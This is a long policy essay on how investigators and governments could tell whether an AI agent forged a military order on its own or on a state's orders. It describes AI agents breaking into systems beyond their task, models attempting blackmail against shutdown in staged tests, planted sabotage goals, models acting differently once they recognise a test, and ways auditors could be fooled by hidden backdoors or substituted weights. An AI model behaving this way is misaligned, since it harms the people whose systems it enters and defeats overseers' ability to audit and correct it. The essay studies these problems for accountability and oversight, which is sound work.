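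If these tests find nothing, there may still be a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of four words from a list of 2,000. There are 16 trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 500 years. Ordinary prompts would almost never contain the right one, so even millions of clean runs would be weak evidence that there is no backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can give a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal.

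Unlike an ordinary auditor, investigators of a real incident know of an occasion when the agent misbehaved, so any trigger was probably in what the agent read that night. They could replay the transcript, removing one passage at a time, to see when the forgeries stop. If they stop when an irrelevant phrase or a date is removed, a backdoor becomes the leading explanation. If they stop only when the agent gets an easier task, it probably forged the order to complete the original one. But a transcript may omit some of the text the model received, as OpenClaw's does, and a trigger may consist of several passages.

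Finding the trigger would not reveal who planted it. C could say that a foreign service had poisoned its data, and no one could tell from the weights alone whether this was true.

### Training records, retraining and METR's list

To check that claim, investigators would need to know what data C had used, where each part came from, when C added it and who approved it. They could search the data for examples of forged orders or of states tricked into fighting. If C's own officers had written those examples, C would have little basis for blaming a foreign service. If the examples came from a public website, investigators would need to find out who had put them there.

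Searching the training data for obvious examples might not be enough. Treutlein and colleagues removed the instructions to commit sabotage, and the reasoning about it, from the transcripts they used to train their saboteur models. One of these models still completed a sentence about its next deployment with "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." The researchers think it may have picked up the goal from patterns in the data that a reader would not notice.

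Even with its own records, Anthropic could not find a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found examples of such reasoning in the training runs, but they did not become more frequent as training went on. Investigators of C's model might therefore get every record they ask for and still be unable to say where the tendency came from.

Retraining is a more direct test. Investigators train the model again without the suspect data and see whether it still forges orders. If it doesn't, but a second model retrained with the data does, the data probably caused the behaviour. Fully retraining a large model would be very expensive, so they might start from a checkpoint saved just before C added the data, or train a smaller model. However, a smaller model might be unable to forge an order even with the data. Even after a clear result, investigators would still have to find out why C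 included the data.

METR asked for much of this after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- use complete transcripts, or the original test environments, to reconstruct the incident;
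- interview staff;
- have a model sort through the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training;
- for the most thorough inquiries, remove parts of the training data and measure the effect.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this list, since it could not query the main model and had agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. Its later agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Under that agreement, METR receives transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff can share confidential information with it.

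### Natural goals and models that recognise a test

Nearly all the success rates above come from models whose flaws researchers planted, and such flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which found that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that arose over months of varied training might be spread more widely, and auditors might have no clear model to compare against.

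On the other hand, developers would not have trained a model to conceal a goal they didn't know about. Mythos 5's recklessness was not planted, and it was easy to reproduce once Anthropic knew what to test. In a simulated version of the incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. But Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how serious the problem was. So the published success rates may overstate or understate how often audits would find natural goals, and an audit that found no such goal in C's model would be only modest evidence that it had none.

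A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers suppressed its internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

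This suggests that investigators could partly correct for test recognition, though C could object that the altered model is not the one that forged the order. A less intrusive method is to restart the agent from the middle of its real transcript, so that it sees the same messages it saw that night. The agent may still recognize the test if the simulated network behaves oddly.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The essay on model forensics describes Gemini models that worked out which bad action a test was meant to detect and took it on purpose. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. If C's model forged orders in a laboratory after writing that nothing there was real, an inquiry would learn little about whether it would deceive a real government.

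### Missing or altered weights

C might delete the model before anyone could examine it, or hand over a different one. AuditBench planted each behaviour by training a relatively small set of extra numbers and adding them to a public model's weights. If C had planted a goal in the same way, it could leave out those numbers and give investigators the harmless original.

Investigators could check for a crude substitution by calculating how likely the model they received was to write the text in the transcript. If the model gives much of that text a very low probability, it is probably the wrong model, or the transcript is false. A slightly altered copy would be much harder to detect. C could offer stronger evidence that it handed over the original model if it had deposited a hash of the weights with an outside party before the crisis, as it could with its logs.

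If C had deleted its copy of the model, another might survive with the company that built it or on servers in another country. If the agent used a public model, investigators could at least test the version that C started from. If that version forged orders under the same instructions, investigators could explain the behaviour without C's changes. If it did not, C's changes or the agent's stored memory might be responsible, and investigators could not examine either. They could not treat the deletion as proof of guilt, because a government might have the same safety reasons as OpenAI did for disabling a dangerous model.

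## Incidents that came out through company disclosures and leaks

Investigators can audit a model only after someone has linked it to an incident. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days, but Australia's government learned that an AI agent had entered one of its systems only when the developer wrote to tell it. Other incidents became public through a developer's review of old test records, a newspaper report or leaked documents.

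### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model how much Australia's government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures, and on 18 June (early on the 19th in Canberra) it opened non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This account comes from OpenAI, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the access.

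OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, at an address for the public to report security flaws.

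Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message the next afternoon. By 15 September they had confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability, and they rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on the 24th.

OpenAI could have disclosed the breach sooner, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. According to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, the breach did not come up at that meeting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that without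 OpenAI's email the breach "might not have been discovered".

### What Canberra's own records could show

The portal's logs probably recorded which files the agent requested, when, and from what network address. Services Australia reviewed its logs in September, but to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. An analyst reading them in June without the email would have seen an anonymous visitor making odd requests before dawn. The agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By comparing the two agencies' logs, the analyst might have inferred that someone wanted health statistics and was probably using software to get them. The logs very probably would not have shown that the software was an AI agent, that it belonged to OpenAI, or what it had been told to do.

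Whether the agent broke in at all is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest entrance that needed no password. The "internal file names" that Albanese mentioned may have been in that public code, and the files the agent wrote may have been chart images, which the portal generated for every chart request. Since then, OpenAI has acknowledged that its model ran commands on the server, and the released papers show that the agency's testers confirmed a vulnerability. Both facts make a break-in more likely, but the agent may not have used the vulnerability, and neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote.

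OpenAI's account also changed. In its email, the company said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A written briefing on 18 September gave the responsible minister almost the same assurance. But in a public post on 29 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a web-scanning service to show that agents had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare in May and June. It linked those agents to groups that others had already attributed to OpenAI. The Australian government might have identified the operator this way without the email, but only by building on earlier cases, and it still would not have known the agent's task.

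The claim that nobody ordered the agent into the portal depends on OpenAI's word. It is believable, because the admission embarrassed the company and a spy would have little use for data on regional spending on skin medicines. But Kwon told the inquiry that others might deliberately use agents this way. If Australian analysts had found the traces during a confrontation with another state, they could reasonably have suspected that state of exploring government networks before an attack, and they would have found nothing in the portal's records to show otherwise.

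The official inquiries have added little that the public can check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's promise to examine why government systems missed the breach. On 10 November he released 18 recommendations from a rapid review but withheld the findings, apparently on national security grounds, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

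### Breaches during tests at Anthropic and Google

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests dating back to April. It found the breaches by reviewing records of its own tests. A developer can do this because it keeps transcripts even of runs that nobody thought suspicious at the time. Reviewers can search these for signs that an agent meant to work on a simulated network had contacted real machines.

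Such searches have become enormous. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had gone through "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breach of an Australian government website. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that helped it review about 50 petabytes of data, and it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so it would not catch anything earlier. People cannot read this much text, and if an automated search misses a breach, the company will sincerely report that there was none.

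Contractors may hold part of the evidence. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI post about a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, so the model broke into a real website. An investigator of a similar incident could compare the contractor's records with the developer's.

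Google confirmed in September that its model Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a security test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the incident. The same month, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about programming. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that the company was working on one.

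| Case | Event | Developer knew | Public knew | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September, from the government | 98 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic | Up to four months |
| Three companies (Google) | May | By September | September, from a newspaper | About four months |

In the Medicare case, 55 of the 98 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency, and the government took 14 more to tell the public. Better monitoring can shorten the first delay. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches models in training as they work, and that this had let it alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

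### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published findings from nearly 400 pages of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, builds profiles of individuals and uses AI to write messages tailored to each person. They include files on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

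Outside analysts had studied Chinese influence campaigns in both places for years. They worked mostly from what the campaigns posted, as Citizen Lab did when it traced the accounts that spread the Evin Prison clip. The GoLaxy papers identified a contractor and showed how it planned to choose its targets, including people it might never have messaged. Studying published posts could not have revealed the files on members of Congress, because GoLaxy had not yet used them in any known campaign.

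The papers are weaker evidence of what the company did, because a contractor's proposals describe what it wants to sell and may be exaggerated. The researchers did not show that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States. GoLaxy denied building a network of bots, profiling people psychologically, or doing any work on elections or Hong Kong. But after the *New York Times* asked about the documents, the company began removing references to its government work from its website, which makes the denial harder to believe.

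If an agent built on such a system later forged a military order, investigators could learn from papers like these what people had designed it to do. A plan in the papers to set two governments against each other would be evidence against the agent's operators. If the papers covered only election propaganda, the forgery might have been the agent's idea, though an official could have given it a new instruction after the leak.

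### Who would know

Suppose an agent run by a company for C's intelligence service forged B's attack order. The people at the company who might know about the forgery are the engineers who started the agent, the staff who receive its alerts and the lawyers who decide what to tell the client. Those in the ministry who might know are the officer who set the task, the officer's superiors and the analysts who read the agent's reports.

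Officials considered the Medicare breach minor, but within nine days of the email, news of it had reached security analysts, executives, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and the offices of seven members of the government. Some of these people were already worried about publicity. Garrett McDonald, who was in charge of information security at Services Australia, texted that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". The message became public through a senator's request, which a government at war would probably refuse.

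Few of these people would know the whole story. Kwon told the inquiry that he did not believe OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia, and offered to check. Guardian Australia reported days later that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text.

A leak can also prove that someone gave an order more easily than it can prove that no one did, because an insider who never saw an order can only report not having seen one. The best leaked evidence that the agent acted on its own would be messages from before anyone accused C, in which the engineers ask each other who told the agent to send the forgery. C's officials could fake such an exchange, but to make it convincing they would have to plan it before anyone discovered the forgery.

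### What would keep them quiet

In older cases, participants mostly talked after their side had lost or many years had passed, partly because of secrecy laws. In Britain, members of the intelligence services who disclose secret information without permission cannot argue in their defence that the public needed to know. In 2024 an Australian court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer, to more than five years in prison for giving journalists classified documents about Australian forces in Afghanistan.

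Some people leak despite the risk. In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, leaked a memo in which the American NSA asked for help in spying on members of the UN Security Council before a vote on Iraq. *The Observer* published it on 2 March, and the invasion began 18 days later. Prosecutors charged Gun and then dropped the case. The memo was genuine, but someone at the newspaper had changed its American spellings to British ones, and sceptics in the United States cited these as a sign of forgery. A leaker who wanted A and B to believe a transcript would do better to pass on the original files, with their hashes, than a retyped copy.

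Contracts can stop people from speaking out even if they never handled a state secret. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists exposed it. A company that works for an intelligence service can add its own confidentiality terms to the government's, and an engineer there may not be allowed to describe a problem to a lawyer.

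Loyalty may be the hardest obstacle to overcome. C is not at war in the example, but an engineer there might fear that A and B would both retaliate if they learned where the forgery came from. If A's own agency had run the agent, an insider who exposed it would be telling A's soldiers, while they were fighting, that their government had attacked B because of its own software. Someone who believed B was an enemy anyway could easily decide to wait.

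### Duties to report

When the Medicare breach came to light, OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report it to the Australian government. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that the decision to notify was theirs. OpenAI applied its own disclosure thresholds and judged that the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare had not met them, so it did not tell the institute until 24 September.

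Laws elsewhere set deadlines, though each covers only certain kinds of harm.

| Law | Deadline | Military and security exemption |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Largely follows California's definitions |
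| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

Under SB 53, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident), and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that greatly increases such a risk. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not qualify, but a forged order that led to air raids might if a private developer had lost control of the agent. If the developer had been working for the US government, it could try to claim the exemption for lawful federal activity.

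Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Fortune (2026) gives its reporting deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents, though these come from the code of practice, not Article 55. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when. A developer can therefore meet its reporting duty without the public learning of the incident.

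A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report nearly four weeks earlier than the actual one. Neither limit would have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. That delay would be too long in the example, where A bombs the airfields on the first night.

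### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The law does not give them the same protection for going to a newspaper or a foreign government. Engineers in other roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

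Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to respond or the danger is imminent. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an employee of an intelligence service would usually have to use official channels, such as an inspector general or a parliamentary committee. These can work well if the people running them are independent, but A would not learn from them that it had been deceived.

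The Australian government plans to introduce legislation on AI incidents in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the main recommendations that the government accepted, which include deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour, protections for developers and others who disclose incidents, and possibly a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The criminal offence might make developers more careful, but a company that expects prosecution has more reason to stay silent, so the protections for disclosure would have to be strong.

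Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary inquiry advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, so that the companies would not decide whether to disclose them. Such an expert might have told the Australian government about the Medicare breach in August. But C's intelligence service would be very unlikely to let one observe the AI agents it ran itself.

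## Whether governments would accept the finding

Even if an independent expert had watched C's agent forge the attack order on its own initiative, A and B might not believe the expert's report. C would benefit from the finding, because other governments would blame it less for losing control of a machine than for plotting a war. B, which lost its airfields, would have a stronger claim to compensation if C's government had plotted the war. A's ministers would find it easier to tell voters that a hostile government had deceived them than to admit that they bombed a neighbour because of a program's output.

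Iranian air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board, and Canada had to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted shooting down the plane and blamed human error. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled, in a case that Iran did not contest, that the attack was more likely than not an intentional act of terrorism. A month later the Canadian government's own forensic team found no evidence of premeditation, though it blamed Iran's leaders for recklessness. If C first denied everything and then blamed its agent, it would have the same trouble being believed.

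C risks almost nothing by saying that the agent acted alone, so the statement should persuade almost nobody. Suppose A's analysts initially think it is 20 per cent likely to be true. C would certainly make the statement if innocent, and would make it nine times out of ten if guilty, so hearing it should raise their estimate only to about 22 per cent.

Suppose that 60 per cent of innocent governments would open their agent's weights and logs to inspectors, but only 5 per cent of guilty ones would. If C opens them, the estimated chance that it is innocent rises to 75 per cent, even before the inspectors examine anything. If C refuses, the estimate falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why refusal is hard to interpret. Four in ten innocent governments would also refuse, because they have other secrets to protect.

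### Evidence that would be costly to fake

To fake a convincing case, a guilty C would need a model that forges orders unprompted, transcripts that match it, and hashes of both that an outside party had received before the crisis. The transcripts would also have to agree with records in other countries, which C does not control. A government might manage this if it prepared its excuse months ahead, but almost certainly not if it improvised after being caught.

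C would have security reasons not to hand over the weights and logs. If its intelligence service used the agent to monitor foreign armies, the logs would reveal which communications C could intercept. Anyone who copied the weights could search for inputs that fool the model, and C might have to retire the system. To show that the tendency to forge had arisen by accident, C would also have to hand over training records, which might describe its other military projects.

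C could limit the damage by letting inspectors run the model in a guarded room without taking a copy. A partial precedent comes from arms control. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on "information barriers", instruments that measure a sealed container and show inspectors only whether it passes an agreed test, such as holding more than a certain amount of plutonium. Inspectors of C's model could see how often it forged an order in agreed tests without seeing how it worked. But no instrument can measure whether an officer asked for the forgery, so somebody whom A and B trust would have to read the officers' messages, including the secret ones.

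A confession is also more convincing when the culprit could have stayed silent, as OpenAI could have over the Medicare portal. If C discovered the forgery that night and warned A before the bombers took off, A would have a strong reason to think C did not want a war. The same message a week later, after investigators had traced the forgery to C's servers, would do little to convince A.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

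Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* how American officials and analysts handled a simulated attack by an unknown culprit. RAND, an American research organisation, ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. The 50 players acted as senior officials on the committee that advises the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth session, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

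Each session lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries had reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

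During the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

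The players thought the United States could either mobilise against China or ask for its help, but not both. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

Afterwards, the players wanted ways to identify an agent's owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger.

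The exercise is good evidence that attribution would matter to American officials, but poor evidence of what would convince them, because the organisers announced in the second turn that AI agents were responsible and the players had to accept it. Nobody played a Chinese government protesting its innocence. Smith and colleagues also report the discussions without counting how many players favoured each response. In a useful variation, the organisers would give the players a Chinese admission that one of China's agents had escaped, along with incomplete logs, and ask whether they believed it.

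RAND has since run an exercise in which the government had a stake in the AI that caused the problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France where senior officials had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks.

### Legal responsibility without an order

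International law might hold C responsible even if A and B accepted that no official had ordered the forgery. The main rules are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the UN's International Law Commission. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regularly apply them, and states accept many of them as binding custom.

| Article | A state is responsible for | When it would cover the forged order |
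|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and intelligence services | C's intelligence service ran the agent |
| 7 | Organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity | C's officers had forbidden the forgery, but the service's agent sent it anyway |
| 8 | People or groups acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control | C told a private company to carry out the deception |
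| 11 | Other conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A private company's agent forged the order, and C openly claimed the act |

The argument against C's excuse is straightforward if its intelligence service ran the agent. The service is an organ of the state, even though an AI is not, and the agent was using the service's access to do its work. Under article 7 it would not matter that the agent went beyond its instructions. An arbitrator applied this principle in 1929 to two Mexican officers who had shot a Frenchman, Jean-Baptiste Caire, after he failed to give them money. Nobody had ordered the killing, but the officers had used their position to carry it out, so Mexico was responsible. Japan was responsible for its officers' actions at Mukden under the same principle.

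C's lawyers could reply that article 7 concerns human officials who abuse their powers. An officer who disobeys still makes a decision in the state's service, whereas nobody in C's service decided to forge anything. On this view, C itself only deployed and supervised the agent, and should be liable only if it did so carelessly. The argument is serious, but accepting it would let governments avoid responsibility by giving officials' work to software. It would be more persuasive if an outsider had hijacked the agent, because C would then have lost control of it to another party.

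If a private company ran the agent for its own purposes, C's position would be much stronger. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, interprets "control" narrowly. In a 1986 case about rebels whom the United States had armed and financed in Nicaragua, the court required effective control of the particular operations in which the rebels broke the law, and found that the United States did not have it. Licensing or funding a company would therefore not be enough to establish control.

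Article 11 would rarely help B either. The standard example of adoption is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held that the seizure became Iran's own act once Iran's leaders approved it and kept the hostages. If C quietly benefited from the war without claiming the forgery, it would probably not have adopted the forgery.

According to the International Law Commission's commentary (2001), the conduct must also break one of the state's obligations, and a failure to act can do so. C's best defence may be that it broke none. The nearest treaty is a little-used 1936 convention prohibiting broadcasts that incite war or spread harmful statements the broadcaster knows or ought to know are false, but a secret military message is not a broadcast. B would have to rely on general duties, such as the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs, and lawyers disagree about which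 of these a state can break without intending to.

C might also plead force majeure, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to meet its obligations. But a state cannot use this excuse under article 23 if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a government that connected an agent to military networks would struggle to show that it had done neither.

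### What the International Court of Justice would need

The ICJ has held a state responsible without learning who committed the act. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. In 1949 the judges found that Britain had not proved this, and they did not identify who laid the mines. They still held Albania responsible, because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts the court sent to the coast concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

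The judges also considered how a victim can prove its case when the evidence is in another state's territory. They allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided it left no reasonable doubt, but did not presume that Albania knew about the mines just because the mines were in its waters. B's lawyers could use the same approach. If C's monitoring software had raised an alarm hours before the bombing, and C's staff had opened it and then deleted it, judges might infer that C knew of the forgery and should have warned A and B, without deciding whether the agent had acted on its own.

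Proving that C had plotted the war would be harder. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided a case in which Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. According to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, charges of exceptional gravity require evidence that is "fully conclusive", and so does attributing the acts to a state. *Evidentiary issues in the ICJ's genocide judgment* argues that this amounted in practice to the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a thesis on the court's standards of proof, Bills finds that they are more flexible for less serious allegations.

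The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, killing more than 7,000 Muslim men. Serbia had given these forces considerable money and military support. But the judges did not attribute the massacre to Serbia, because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia directed or effectively controlled it. They did find that Serbia had violated its duties to prevent genocide and to cooperate with the tribunal trying suspects (Palassis, 2017). For the duty to prevent, they required proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the charge.

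The ICJ might therefore be able to find that C had failed to control its agent long before it could determine who had decided on the forgery. In the Bosnian case, the judges applied the rule that a party asserting a fact must prove it, so if C's defence depended on the agent having acted alone, C could be expected to prove that the agent had done so.

Secrecy might hurt C's case in court less than A estimates. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, and the ICJ drew no conclusion from its refusal. In 2007 the court declined Bosnia's requests that it obtain unedited copies of documents that Serbia had partly withheld, though it noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions. C could also refuse to appear, because the court can judge only states that have consented to its jurisdiction. Bosnia relied on a clause in the Genocide Convention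 to establish jurisdiction, and waited almost 14 years for its judgment.

### Bodies that could investigate

A joint inquiry can begin without the suspect's consent. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a joint investigation team, which used wreckage, intercepted telephone calls and residents' pictures of the launcher on the road. In September 2016 the team reported that the launcher had come from Russia, and in May 2018 it named the Russian army brigade that owned the launcher.

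Russia, which had already vetoed a UN tribunal in 2015, rejected the findings and proposed other explanations. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022, and the investigators suspended their work in February 2023. They had strong indications, but no conclusive proof, that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system. Tracing the weapon had taken them about four years. After more than eight, because the evidence they needed was in Russia, they still could not identify the crew or say why it had fired, which is the question that matters most in the case of C's agent.

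Their work still mattered because governments that accepted it could impose sanctions and relatives could go to court. An inquiry into the forged order might likewise convince neutral states without convincing A or B. It would need members each side trusts, which would probably rule out a team chosen only by A, B and their allies.

States can also create a permanent body before they need it. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. The next year the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted to let the organisation identify culprits itself. An AI inquiry body that depended on the Security Council could be ended the same way if C,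 or a friend of C, held a veto.

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a RAND report by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, recommended something similar for cyberattacks. It proposed a consortium of independent experts with no government members, so that nobody could dismiss its findings as one state's propaganda. Such a consortium would lack governments' intercepted communications, but that might matter less if C's agent ran on a commercial model and the developer shared its records.

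### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel through which either could tell the other about an AI accident. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments also established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

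Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different ideas of what the channel was for. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought an agent entering a foreign website without permission might justify a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. In the example, a forged military order might cause neither kind of harm until someone acted on it, so a threshold based on damage would trigger a notice too late.

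Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because otherwise it could pass on only what they chose to disclose. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods of testing models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, quotes Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. BigGo Finance's *US,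 China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator and a weak source.

The result most relevant to a military crisis came the next day, when Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement would not have stopped the bombing in the example, because human ministers ordered it.

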